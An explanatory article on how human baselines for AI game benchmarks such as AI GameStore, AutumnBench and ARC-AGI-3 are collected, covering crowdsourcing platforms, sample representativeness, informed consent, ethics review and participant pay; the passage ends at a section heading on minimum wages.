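# Crowdsourced Human Baselines for AI Game Evaluations: Ethics, Quality Control and Interpretation

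## What a human baseline is and how one is collected

A human baseline is a measured level of human performance on a test, which researchers use as the reference for an AI system's score. Games have served as tests of machine intelligence since the early chess programs. Chess and Go already had champions and rated players to compare AI systems with. Many newer tests use games that nobody has played before, because researchers want to see how an agent, an AI system that chooses its actions in a game step by step, handles rules it did not meet in training. Since a new game has no champions or rated players, its makers have to find people, pay them to play and record how they do. Many now recruit them through a crowdsourcing platform, a website where registered members of the public take on short paid tasks.

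### Why a raw score means little

A score of 500 points can be excellent in one game and poor in another. For *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) built 100 small games modelled on popular titles from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam, and each game keeps score in its own way. An average of the raw scores would mostly reflect the games that award points by the thousand, so they express each agent's score as a share of the median human score on the same game before combining the games.

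*ARC-AGI-3* is the third in a series of reasoning tests from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation (2026). It counts moves rather than points, measuring how many an agent takes on each level of an unfamiliar puzzle game. That count has to be compared with how many moves people need, since a hundred moves is wasteful on a level that people finish in ten but respectable on one that takes them ninety.

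A score needs a human reference even when its range is fixed. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) scores each problem in its AutumnBench test from 0 to 1. If an agent averages 0.4, the agent may be weak or the problems may be unreasonable. The paper provides two machine reference points. Random guessing among six answers is right one time in six, and a program with access to each game's source code roughly indicates how well an agent with perfect knowledge of the rules would score. Human results show whether a person with a few minutes and no source code can solve the problems, which neither machine reference can establish. They also expose broken games. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, kept a game only if at least two people had solved all of it the first time they saw it.

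A human score also depends on the conditions under which it was collected. In *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about images. When they saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they answered 66.9% correctly. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they answered 81.0% correctly on the same items. Of the same 20 AI models, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second.

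Published papers rarely report how they collected their human baselines. Of the 101 benchmark papers that Kang and colleagues audited, 52 had no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without the number of people behind it, and only one stated a time limit. The original studies may well have been careful, as the auditors note, but readers can't check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, lists the details needed, none of which are specific to those fields: the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had during the test, the summary statistic, and any differences between the human test and the AI's.

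### How a crowdsourcing platform works

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the model for later crowdsourcing platforms, launched in 2005 as a marketplace for small jobs that computers could not do, such as labelling data or answering surveys, often for a few cents each. Customers paid only after accepting the work (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). The site closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). It is still relevant because much of the research on the quality of online participants' data used it.

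Prolific, the platform behind both of the online game studies described below, works on the same principle but has stricter entry checks. Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack* reports that the company invites 13% of the people on its waiting list to apply and that 55% of those pass, or about one in fourteen of the waiting list. Applicants show a government identity document and record a live video selfie. Prolific also checks their phone number, email and internet address, looks for signs of rushing or AI use, and later asks members for new selfies without warning.

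A researcher who posts a study sets the pay (above a platform minimum), the number of places, and the filters that decide which members are eligible. Filters include country of residence, first language, student status and handedness. Prolific acknowledges that most of the answers are self-reported, so a filter for native English speakers selects people who have said they are native speakers. The game usually runs on the researchers' own website, and participants return to the platform with a completion code to prove they finished. Gureckis Lab's Smile software, which runs experiments of this kind, derives each code from the participant's data file, so a researcher can detect a code that someone else has passed on.

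Payment then depends on the researcher's decision. On Prolific, a researcher can approve a submission and pay for it, reject it, or ask the participant to return it. Returns are suitable for cases such as a technical fault, an unfinished session or a withdrawal of consent, and they free the place for someone else. If the researcher does nothing for 21 days, Prolific approves the submission automatically. The platform also calculates each participant's approval rate, the proportion of their submissions that researchers approved rather than rejected, and lets researchers filter on it. Participants with too many rejections lose their accounts.

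An approval rate is a weak measure of quality. By Prolific's count, researchers rejected only 0.5% of submissions on the platform in 2025, so most members' rates are probably very close to 100% and a filter can exclude few people. The company reads the low figure as evidence that its entry checks work, but it also tells researchers to keep rejections to a minimum, which would lower the figure anyway. Prolific suggests that researchers consider approving people who clearly tried but produced poor data, then leaving them out of the analysis. A high rate means that a member has seldom given researchers grounds for complaint, but it isn't evidence of skill at games.

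### From recruitment to a summary number

Researchers first decide who should play and how many players they need, then choose filters and screening questions to match. Warrier and colleagues accepted only English speakers and screened out colour-blind people, since their games consist of coloured grid cells. Anyone who signs up should first see a consent page that explains what the session involves and what the researchers will record. At a university, an ethics board will normally have reviewed that page along with the rest of the plan. Participants can still withdraw later, and if they do, Prolific advises researchers to delete their data.

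Players then receive instructions, which range from a full tutorial to almost nothing. AutumnBench players got a tutorial on the interface and the kind of question they would face. ARC-AGI-3 players got no task-specific instructions, because working out the rules and the goal is the test. The software then assigns each person a handful of games, since nobody can play a hundred in one sitting, and the researchers spread the assignments so that every game gets enough players. As a result, the baseline for a single game may come from about ten people, and one unusually good or bad player can shift it.

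The software keeps a log during play. AI GameStore stored the score every half second and a recording of the whole session. Both AI GameStore and ARC-AGI-3 allowed only first-run play, a person's first attempt at a game they have never seen, because a second attempt would also measure practice.

Researchers run attention and comprehension checks alongside the play. An attention check has an obvious correct response, so only someone who isn't reading will miss it. A comprehension check tests whether the participant has understood the instructions. Kang and colleagues kept data from 100 online participants, of whom 84 passed all eight attention checks and none failed more than two.

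After the session, the researcher decides separately whether to pay the participant and whether to use the data. An exclusion rule, which states when a participant's results are left out of the analysis, applies only to the second decision, so a person can earn the full fee and still not count towards the baseline. The researchers then reduce the remaining scores for each game to one number, which can be the median or a higher point in the ranking. AI GameStore, AutumnBench and ARC-AGI-3 each use a different point.

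### Three studies

Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people through Prolific for AI GameStore. An AI model had written the games from descriptions of the originals, and the researchers had played and corrected each one until it worked. Each participant played 10 of the 100 games, drawn at random, in one 120-second session per game. That makes 1,060 sessions, an average of 10.6 per game. Players could fail and try again within a session, so the study measures only what a person can learn in two minutes. Forty-five of the games reward quick reactions, and the other 55 are closer to puzzles or turn-based games, with little time pressure.

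AutumnBench separates learning from testing. Warrier and colleagues built 43 small worlds on coloured grids, each with its own hidden rules. A participant first explores a world by pressing keys and clicking cells, with no score to chase, and can reset it to the beginning at any time. When ready, the participant moves on to a test of one of three types:

- filling in a hidden part of the final picture in a sequence, from six options;
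- spotting the moment at which one of the rules changes;
- steering part of the grid into a target pattern.

There are 129 problems, with three tests in each of 43 worlds. The team recruited 517 people through Prolific, and each attempted five problems of a single type. About 20 people therefore attempted each problem, roughly double the number of players used for each AI GameStore baseline.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested people in person for ARC-AGI-3 instead of using crowdsourcing. It brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Participants played a series of turn-based puzzle games, each with several levels. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to wrap up after 20 minutes and a hard stop at 30. They earned a fixed fee plus a bonus for every game they solved. The Foundation also used the sessions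 for quality control, returning a game to its developer when too few people solved it. It tested 414 candidate games and assembled a final set of 135 from them.

The number of participants in this study is uncertain. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts, but *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation's blog post announcing the release of the human data, reports 458 participants. Neither explains the difference. The paper's own figures are also hard to reconcile. Its totals work out to about six attempts per person, but the Foundation reports an average of about nine games per session. They also work out to about seven attempts per candidate game, but the Foundation gives a figure of ten people per game. These gaps may exist partly because an attempt counted only if it lasted more than 30 actions and less than 30 minutes. The Foundation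 also excluded the sessions of some participants who rushed. Each of the 25 games with public recordings has at least ten plays.

At a testing centre, the organiser can supply the computer and the room, and staff can see who is playing and whether they have a phone out or a friend beside them. Online platforms check identity at registration and occasionally afterwards, but during the session the researcher knows only what the software logs. The player may be using a tiny laptop, minding a child, or consulting a chatbot in another tab. The Foundation does not describe how closely its staff watched players, so it is unclear how fully the study used the advantages of a testing centre.

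Kang and colleagues ran their image experiment both in person and online. The 20 in-person participants used a calibrated monitor and a chin rest. The 100 online participants matched a box on the screen to a credit card so that the software could size the images correctly. Image timing was more consistent online. Nine in ten of the nominal 80-millisecond images stayed up for 80 to 85 milliseconds on participants' own computers, against 69 to 121 milliseconds in person. Participants did best under the same viewing condition in both settings. Software can evidently control some testing conditions remotely, though it cannot check a participant's surroundings. Testing in person does not guarantee effort either. The Foundation threw out sessions from participants at its testing centre who had skipped the hard games to get through more of the easy ones.

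A human baseline raises two main questions. The first is whether the researchers obtained it fairly, from people who knew what they were agreeing to and got a decent return for their time. The second is whether it measures what the researchers say it measures. A single choice often affects both. The Foundation attributed the skipping to a misreading of its bonus for each solved game, so a pay rule had changed how some people played.

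## Whom the players represent

The reference population is the group whose performance researchers want a baseline to describe. The participants are a sample of that group, often a convenience sample, which means people the researchers could easily reach. A reader who treats a score from 100 such people as a fact about "humans" is assuming that other people would have scored about the same.

### Three meanings of "human-level"

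"Human-level" can refer to at least three kinds of player. A typical adult is near the middle of the whole adult population, which includes many people who never play video games. A motivated novice has never seen the game but wants to beat it and will spend the time to do so. An expert has practised the game. An agent can outperform one kind of player and still be well behind another.

The human scores on GameWorld, a benchmark of 170 tasks in 34 browser games such as Pac-Man, Tetris and Minesweeper, come from two computer science graduate students, one a novice and the other practised. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GameWorld* that even the best agent was "far from achieving human capabilities on video games". Later that year, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported in *VISTA* that they gave GPT-5.6 Sol a harness that lets it look back at any earlier frame of a game, and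 the model outscored the novice.

The practised student, who had studied the rules and rehearsed the controls, completed 77.1% of the tasks. In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in GameWorld's own harness, and it completed 54.1%. The earlier model had therefore passed "human level" only if that means the other student's score, and the newer one was still far short of the practised student's.

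Neither student represents a population. A second novice might have scored far higher or lower than the first, and with one person of each kind there is no way to tell. The two scores support the claim that a particular practised student beats the agents, but not a claim about human capabilities in general.

### The Google DeepMind proposal

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school diploma. "Demographically representative" means that groups defined by traits such as age and sex appear in the sample in the same proportions as in the population. The people and the AI systems would take the same tests under the same conditions. The comparison is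 meant to measure how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper breaks down into ten mental faculties such as memory, reasoning and attention.

They give two reasons. First, they want to capture the full range of human ability, which calls for a wide sample. Second, they want to know how a system would cope with real situations. This narrows the sample, because real situations demand knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only as adults, with the help of formal education. Many of the world's adults never finished secondary school, so leaving them out probably makes the baseline harder to beat. That may be reasonable for a test of general intelligence, but it is less obviously right for puzzle games whose designers have tried to make schooling irrelevant.

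With such a sample, researchers could state what percentage of people a system outperforms. A system above the sample's median on all ten faculties would match at least half of these adults on each one. But Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny even of a system in the 99th percentile on every faculty, because no practical sample is likely to include the full extent of human ability. The proposal therefore works much better for comparing a system with typical adults than with experts. Hardly anyone in a random sample will have practised the particular game under test.

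A sample matched on demographics such as age and sex can still contain too many keen gamers. A researcher who wants a typical adult's score at a video game would also need to ask about gaming habits.

### Who actually plays

None of the game studies discussed here recruited a sample like this. Some had no need to, because they make a weaker claim.

DiG-bench (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) consists of 70 text games whose rules and goals the player must discover by experiment. The researchers recruited players through personal and professional networks, direct approaches to academics, professors' nominations of students, and puzzle-solving communities. The players liked puzzles, and some played a single game for more than an hour without a break. Every game had at least one player who beat it on the first attempt. The researchers say they used the plays only to confirm that humans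 could beat the games. One success per game is enough for that, whoever achieves it, so the sample fully supports the claim.

Humans beat every game, but this does not show that an ordinary person could beat the games, or even that any one enthusiast could beat them all. The paper's main chart can obscure this, because its dashed human line at 100% pools the successes of many people, while each bar shows a single model. The best single model, Claude Opus 5, beat 50 games. Pooling the results of the models run in the same basic harness gives 57. That figure is fairer to compare with the humans' 70, though the players were still selected for liking this kind of game.

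*RuleSmith* (2026) has an even narrower sample, since all its human players were authors of the paper. The project uses AI players to adjust the rules of a small strategy game until its two sides, the Empire and the Nomads, win about equally often. To check that the game was also fair for people, four authors played 60 games against each other. All four were graduate students who had played turn-based strategy games before. The Empire won 32 games and the Nomads 28. Three authors then played 120 games against the AI players and won 103.

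These results suggest that the rules don't badly favor one side when experienced players use them. They provide little evidence about newcomers, who might find one side much easier to learn. The paper cautions against treating the 60 games as independent draws from a broad human population. The same four people played all of them, so any quirk in one player's style affects half the games. Most of the AI players' wins came in a participant's first games, before that person had paid attention to the scoring rules. The human score would therefore have been lower if only first games had counted, even among experienced strategy players.

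Students are a more common choice. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 to 30 college students for each of 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules, including one game in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. College students meet the education requirement in the DeepMind proposal, but most of them are young and all are used to being tested. The main comparison also uses only the best student records on each game, so it supports the claim that some students reach higher peak scores than the agents but doesn't establish how an average student, let alone an average adult, compares with them.

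PlayerBench, the test set that Jiang and colleagues built from 50 web games, comes closer to a sample of ordinary novices. Fifteen volunteers answered advertisements and played in their own browsers, and only a person's first attempt at a task counted. The paper describes the resulting score as that of a population of first-time players, "not a single expert". The score does come from more than one person, but calling them a population is generous. They made 302 attempts at 287 tasks, so the human score for nearly every task is one person's first attempt. One volunteer played 67 tasks and another only three. The overall average is still a reasonable estimate of how these 15 people did on unfamiliar games.

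### What is different about platform members

AI GameStore and AutumnBench recruited through Prolific, so they had far more players than the studies above, and those players had no connection to the researchers. Ying and colleagues want to compare AI models with "typical human players". Their participants had an average age of 38.8, and 58 were men, 46 women and two non-binary. This group is much broader than a class of students, but its average age is roughly ten years below that of adults in the United States.

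Age and gender are weak predictors of how well someone plays. Education, gaming experience and familiarity with research studies probably matter more, but one can only infer these from how the platform works. The entry checks and the need to work on a computer probably exclude older and less educated adults disproportionately. Warrier and colleagues narrowed the pool further by screening for language and colour vision.

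Gaming experience is a particular concern for AI GameStore because members who enjoy video games are more likely to sign up for a study about playing them. The games are also adaptations of popular games, each with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. People who compared clips of the adaptations with clips of the originals rated the similarity of the mechanics at 85.6, against 16.8 for unrelated games. Someone who has played the original for a hundred hours is therefore hardly a novice when they first play the adaptation.

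Members who take part in many studies have also clicked through plenty of tutorials and learned to expect questions about the instructions. This should help in a test like AutumnBench, where a player has to learn an odd interface before solving anything. But people who earn a living from short tasks have a reason to finish quickly, which could lower their scores. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so platform members' scores could overstate or understate how well a typical adult would do.

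These two studies can support a claim about adults who use Prolific and chose to take part. The risk of extending that claim to adults in general depends on the size of the difference between people and agents.

### When a large gap is enough

Researchers can reasonably argue that the choice of sample hardly matters if humans are far ahead of the agent. Suppose the agent scores *A*, the sample scores *S*, and the whole reference population would score *T* if tested. Researchers know *A* and *S* but want to compare *A* with *T*. If the sample beats the agent, the population would too, as long as the sample's error (*S* − *T*) is smaller than its lead (*S* − *A*).

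The argument needs three premises. There must be a believable limit on how unusual the sample is. The claim must be only about who is ahead, since an error in the sample changes the size of the gap even when the order stays the same. The gap must also exist on the games the claim is about, because it can be large on average but small on particular games.

AI GameStore's first results meet these conditions for a broad claim. The best model averaged 8.5% of the human median. It could have matched typical adults only if Prolific members outscored them about twelvefold, which is very hard to believe of casual games played for two minutes. The exact figure is less certain, because 8.5% becomes about 17% if Prolific members score twice as high as typical adults. Conclusions about individual games are even less certain. On most of the games where the models made progress, they scored 10–30% of the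 human level, and a person who never plays video games might well do no better than that on a fast one. The models were already ahead on a handful of easy games.

Han and colleagues later ran GPT-5.6 Sol with their harness on ten of the AI GameStore games, and it beat the human median. With the gap closed, the direction of the sample's error matters as well as its size. If Prolific members are better players than typical adults, an agent that beats them has beaten typical adults too. If they are worse, perhaps because they hurry, the agent may not have beaten typical adults. A sample of strong players is therefore a cautious choice for showing that AI has caught up, but a poor one for showing that it lags behind. A baseline that was adequate for showing a lag may be useless for showing that AI has caught up.

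PlayerBench shows that a small gap can depend on a single player. The volunteers averaged 69.4% progress through the tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 62.7%. One volunteer played 67 tasks and supplied nearly a quarter of the human results. Two people can easily differ by 29 points at a video game, and if someone that much weaker had played those tasks instead, the human lead would have been roughly zero.

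The human lead is even smaller in Learn2Play Bench. The best student score on each game averaged 84.3 across games, while the best agent, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, averaged 81.8. Using the top three students per game instead lowers the human average to 79.1, below the agent's. Recruiting more students would probably have raised the top score. With a gap this narrow, the result depends on how many students took part, so "humans outperform agents" is too broad a summary.

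An agent's lead can also be too large for the choice of human players to explain. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, Han and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 with their harness finished every game in 7,302 actions, against a first-time human baseline of 17,135. The human players were free to visit a San Francisco testing centre on a weekday and may well differ from adults elsewhere, but other first-time players would need fewer than half as many actions to erase the agent's lead, which seems unlikely. A practised player who already knew the rules could plausibly do it, so the result is strong evidence about novices but almost none about experts.

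## Informed consent and ethics review

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in a study after the researchers have told them what matters to the decision. Ethics review is a check on the study plan by an independent board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States.

### What consent requires of a game study

Consent has four parts: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and freedom to withdraw. For a game study, disclosure means telling people how long they will play, what they will earn, what the software will record and what the study is for. Researchers don't have to explain how to win, because someone who agrees to tackle an unfamiliar puzzle, as ARC-AGI-3's players did, has agreed to start without the solution. Withholding the purpose of the study is different, because the purpose may affect whether a person wants to take part.

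Online participants can click through a consent page without reading it, so it is hard to ensure that they understand what they are agreeing to. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) told participants in an online auction game about the task, the data the study would record and their right to withdraw, then asked them to confirm their consent. Participants had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could play, but those questions covered the scoring rule. Another question about the content of the consent page would have shown whether participants had read it.

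Consent is voluntary when nobody pressures the participant. Prolific members can ignore a study listing without consequence. Professors nominated some of the students who played DiG-bench's games, and a student may find it harder to refuse a professor than to ignore a listing.

People are less free to withdraw from a study if they might lose their pay by quitting. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, tested AI models on 24 games in which the players' interests at least partly conflict, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and a simple form of poker. They also recruited 50 people to play all 24, which they expected to take each person 10 to 12 hours over several days. Participants could stop at any time, but the protocol leaves payment for unfinished work to the crowdsourcing platform's usual policies. Someone who wants to quit after eight hours may not know whether they will be paid for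 that time, which is a strong reason to stay. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation likewise describes its fixed fee as payment for completing the session, and doesn't explain what someone who left early would have received.

### When players count as human subjects

The main US rules are in title 45, part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46). Their core is called the Common Rule because many federal agencies have adopted the same text. It defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, and then uses, studies or analyses that information. People are also subjects if a researcher works with private information that identifies them, even without meeting them. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge.

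Much depends on the word "about", because someone who labels photographs gives researchers information about the photographs, while someone who plays a game for a baseline gives them information about how well people play, and so about themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its testing a "controlled study" and presents it as evidence of how real people learn and solve new problems, so the testing closely fits both definitions.

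In many cases, it is less clear whether crowdworkers count as human subjects. Divyansh Kaushik, Zachary Lipton and Alex John London found in *Resolving the Human-Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022) that some institutions treat all such workers as human subjects while others hold that they rarely are, and that few machine learning papers involving crowdwork mention an IRB. They argue that the question is difficult because workers often do several jobs in one project, supplying some information about the data and some about themselves. Researchers also tend to settle on their questions late and to share their data, so a later team may study something the first team never planned.

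Game baselines fit this description. The Foundation used the same plays to learn about its games, by finding faults in them, and about people, by setting a human baseline. DiG-bench's researchers would have a better case for calling their players testers, because they only checked that people could beat the games. Ying and colleagues recruited two undergraduates to play 30 of the AI GameStore games and propose a new variant of each, which is closer to design work than to taking part in an experiment.

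Kaushik, Lipton and London also describe a loophole. If one team collects data without studying the people who supply it, and another analyses the data without meeting those people or learning their names, neither team has human subjects under the definition, although a single team that did both would. The Foundation has released 342 step-by-step replays of people playing its public games. An outside researcher who used them to study how people learn probably wouldn't need ethics review, provided the replays don't identify anyone, so a board's best opportunity to protect players comes before they are recorded.

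### The exemption for harmless interventions

The Common Rule exempts several kinds of low-risk research with human subjects from full board review, and one exemption fits game baselines almost exactly. It covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance to the intervention and to the collection of their responses. In the wording that the Social Security Administration shares with other agencies, such an intervention is brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting ill effect, and the researcher has no reason to expect that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. The first example in the text is "having the subjects play an online game". If the data are neither anonymous nor harmless if disclosed, a board must carry out a limited review of the privacy safeguards.

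In its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, says that review by an ethics board would probably add little protection for people in benign behavioral interventions, because the risk is low and asking them to agree beforehand respects their autonomy.

The regulation does not set a time limit for "brief". AI GameStore's 20 minutes of play clearly qualify, and ARC-AGI-3's 90-minute sessions probably do. The 10 to 12 hours that Xie and colleagues asked for would be hard to describe as brief.

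The exemption covers only adults, as Campbell University's *A Guidance and Educational Tool for Benign Behavioral Interventions* (2019) notes. This matters to researchers who want a broad sample. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), for example, compared AI models with 575 people in China across a wide range of ages in *MANBench*, a test of reasoning about text and images. A US team that included people under 18 would lose the exemption and would generally need a parent's permission for each child, along with the child's own agreement if the child is old enough to give it. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by restricting their study to adults.

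The exemption also doesn't apply to research that deceives participants about its nature or purposes, unless the researchers tell them beforehand that they will be "unaware of or misled regarding" those things and they agree to take part anyway. The word "unaware" suggests that withholding information counts as deception, as well as lying. *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, William & Mary university's guidance for its own researchers, applies the condition to both.

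Guidance from UC Santa Barbara gives an example of meeting the condition. Researchers randomly assign customers to one of two common tipping policies and then give them an anonymous survey. The researchers hide the study's purpose because knowing it might influence the answers, but they tell everyone at the start that they will reveal certain aspects of the research only at the end. The customers agree to those terms, and the study is exempt.

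### Whom the rules bind

The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts or supports. Ying and colleagues list the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research among their funders, so the rule almost certainly covers the AI GameStore experiment. Many universities apply the same standards to privately funded work.

The Common Rule does not require a private foundation that pays for its own testing to seek ethics review or to obtain consent in any particular form. This applies to the ARC Prize Foundation, which asks the public for donations, unless federal money supported its sessions. The foundation could still have hired an independent review board, as companies do. Participants would want to know the same things regardless of who funded the sessions.

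### The participants who were not told about AI

The Foundation reports that nobody at its sessions mentioned the Foundation or AI testing "at any time". Its participants therefore played without learning who wanted the results or what for. The argument that their consent was incomplete runs as follows:

1. Consent is complete only if researchers disclose what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding.
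2. A reasonable person would want to know that researchers will use their play as a yardstick for AI systems.
3. The Foundation did not tell its participants this.
4. Their consent was therefore incomplete.

The first premise is close to the Common Rule's standard, which refers to the information a reasonable person would want and lists the purposes of the research among the things to disclose. The third premise is the Foundation's own account. The claim that the AI purpose matters to a reasonable person still needs support.

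Some people object to AI development or fear for their jobs, and would rather not help measure how close machines are to matching them. Others would gladly have taken part. The Foundation has published nothing on how many of its participants would have refused, though it could easily have asked them. It withheld the main purpose of the study, which is hard to dismiss as a detail, even if a critic can reply that no study discloses every fact somebody might mind and that the "reasonable person" standard exists to keep the list of required disclosures short.

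### Equal information for people and models

The Foundation wanted people and AI models to have the same information, so it told neither that they were taking an ARC test. The models' instructions begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

This is a good reason to withhold anything that would help someone play. The name ARC might help, because a participant who recognised it could recall the public games. At least one model's answers also seem to reflect detailed knowledge of the series. When the Foundation tested Gemini 3 on an earlier set of ARC puzzles, the model used the correct code for turning numbers into colours, although its instructions mentioned neither the code nor the test. Telling participants that AI systems will attempt the same games gives them no clue to the rules, so the Foundation could have disclosed this purpose while keeping its name out of the sessions.

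Giving participants the same information as a model is the wrong standard for informed consent, because only the participants have to decide whether to take part.

### Whether the purpose changes how people play

A stronger reason for not telling participants the purpose is that knowing it might change their behaviour. If they knew that researchers would compare them with machines, some might try harder and others might not try at all. The Foundation offers no evidence on whether this happens.

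The closest evidence comes from an auction experiment by Ferraz and Houf, who recruited 1,395 people through Prolific to bid for a prize of 100 points, over 30 rounds against the same opponent. Both players paid their final bids but only the higher bidder won the prize, so each had a reason to keep raising. Before the auction, some participants read that they would face a human, an AI trained to imitate humans, an AI trained to play optimally, or just "an AI". Others read that there was an even chance of facing either of two of these, or only that they would face "an opponent". Every description was true. Ferraz and Houf varied the descriptions separately from the actual opponents, so they could estimate the effect of the wording alone.

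When participants faced a human and knew nothing about their opponent, the median price was 56.2 points. Mentioning a human as a possible opponent raised the median by 6.7 points, and mentioning an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8. The label "an AI" alone lowered it by 3.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The imitating AI's label had almost no effect.

A few words about AI can therefore change how people play, depending on the words used. But Ferraz and Houf varied the description of the opponent, not the purpose of the study, and bidders have good reason to respond to an opponent's likely behaviour. ARC-AGI-3's puzzles are for one player, so learning that an AI will later try the same puzzle gives someone no strategic reason to play differently, though it could change their motivation. The weak result for the bare AI label is mildly reassuring, but the study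 may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and an auction is very different from a puzzle. Ferraz and Houf also assigned descriptions to whole sessions rather than to individuals, so other differences between sessions may have contributed to the effects.

The experiment is more relevant to M3-BENCH because all its games involve other players. A participant who suspects that another player is a machine may cooperate or bluff differently, which would change the baseline.

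The Foundation could have tested the effect of disclosure directly by telling a random half of its participants about the AI comparison and counting everyone's moves. If the two halves had played alike, it would have had no scientific reason to withhold the information. If they had played differently, withholding it would have had a real benefit, but the difference would also have suggested that people care about the purpose of the study.

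### Low risk and telling people afterwards

Solving puzzles for a fee carries little risk, as defenders of the Foundation can also point out, so any wrong is small. But SACHRP justifies the exemption by both low risk and agreement in advance, and a person can reasonably object to a use of their work even if it does them no harm.

If the Common Rule had applied, the Foundation could have kept the exemption by telling participants that it was withholding some information. Otherwise, it would have needed a board to approve an altered form of consent. A board can do that for minimal-risk research that could not practicably be done without the change, and where appropriate the researchers must give participants the withheld information afterwards. The Foundation would have struggled to show that mentioning AI would have made its study impracticable.

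Debriefing means telling participants after a study what it was for, including anything the researchers withheld. Participants have already played by then, so debriefing can't make their original agreement informed, but researchers can still give them a choice by offering to delete the data of anyone who objects.

The Foundation mentions no debriefing in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper or in its blog post on the human data, and the phrase "at any time" suggests that there was none, at least during the sessions. The Foundation also doesn't mention consent forms or ethics review, although it describes the fees, the time limits and the participants' backgrounds. Participants may well have signed a form at the testing centre, but readers can't tell whether they did, or whether anyone agreed to have their replays published.

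Xie and colleagues describe a fuller procedure. Their consent page gives the study's purpose as strategic decisions with optional short chat and lists the time, the pay and the data they will record, but it doesn't mention AI. At the end, they briefly tell participants that their anonymised data will help establish a human baseline for evaluating agents' social behaviour. They thus withhold much the same fact as the Foundation did, but reveal it afterwards. They also promise no deception about "data usage", which is hard to reconcile with a consent page that omits the main use. The protocol includes no offer to delete the data of people who dislike what they learn.

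It is unclear whether Xie and colleagues debriefed participants as described. In their ethics statement, they report in the past tense that all participants gave informed consent and could withdraw, but the debriefing appears only in an appendix table written in the present tense, like a plan. The table also has algebraic symbols in place of the numbers of people recruited and excluded, and does not specify whether participants earned a performance bonus, which the researchers must have known after paying everyone. Neither the statement nor the table mentions an ethics board.

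Both teams could have solved most of the problem by adding a sentence or two to the consent page, saying that participants would learn the full purpose at the end and could then have their data deleted. People and models would still have had the same information about the games during play, and anyone uneasy about a hidden purpose could have declined to take part.

### What NeurIPS asks authors to report

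Conferences can ask about ethics review regardless of who funded the study. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has authors complete a checklist with two questions about human participants. One is whether the paper includes the full instructions, with screenshots where applicable, and details of pay. The other is whether it describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks, and whether an IRB or its equivalent approved the study. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and briefly justify each answer.

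Ying and colleagues answered yes to both questions. For the instructions, they point to a public repository that also holds the software participants used to play. On risk and review, they say only that an IRB approved the experiment. This only partly supports their "yes", because the question covers three matters and they don't describe any risks or say whether participants were told about them. The omission probably conceals no harm, since the risks of playing casual games for 20 minutes are slight and the board presumably considered them.

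They also don't name the board, possibly because NeurIPS tells authors to leave out its name from initial submissions to preserve anonymity. Ferraz and Houf name theirs, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and give the approval number, so a reader could ask the board what it approved.

No question on the NeurIPS checklist is directly about informed consent or whether participants knew the study's purpose. Consent comes up only in the notes to a question on new datasets and other assets, where NeurIPS tells authors to discuss how they obtained it from people whose material they use. Ying and colleagues released their human data, but their answer to that question doesn't mention consent. A team could decide not to tell participants that the study was about AI and still truthfully answer yes to both questions on human participants.

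## Fair pay and performance bonuses

Participants in a baseline study give up their time whether they play well or badly, so a fixed fee is a suitable way to compensate them for it. A performance bonus can also give them a reason to play well, but if researchers rely on it to bring a poor fee up to a decent level, the weakest players end up underpaid.

Prolific requires researchers to meet its minimum hourly rate through the fixed fee alone, without counting bonuses, but this can guarantee participants little. For *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 216 people through Prolific to play two trading games with coloured chips in a 30-minute session. Each person received $4 plus the amount their chips had gained in value in one randomly chosen game. The average total was $12.24, so the average bonus was about twice the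 fee. A player who gained nothing in the chosen game earned $4, which is exactly Prolific's minimum for half an hour.

### Which minimum wage applies

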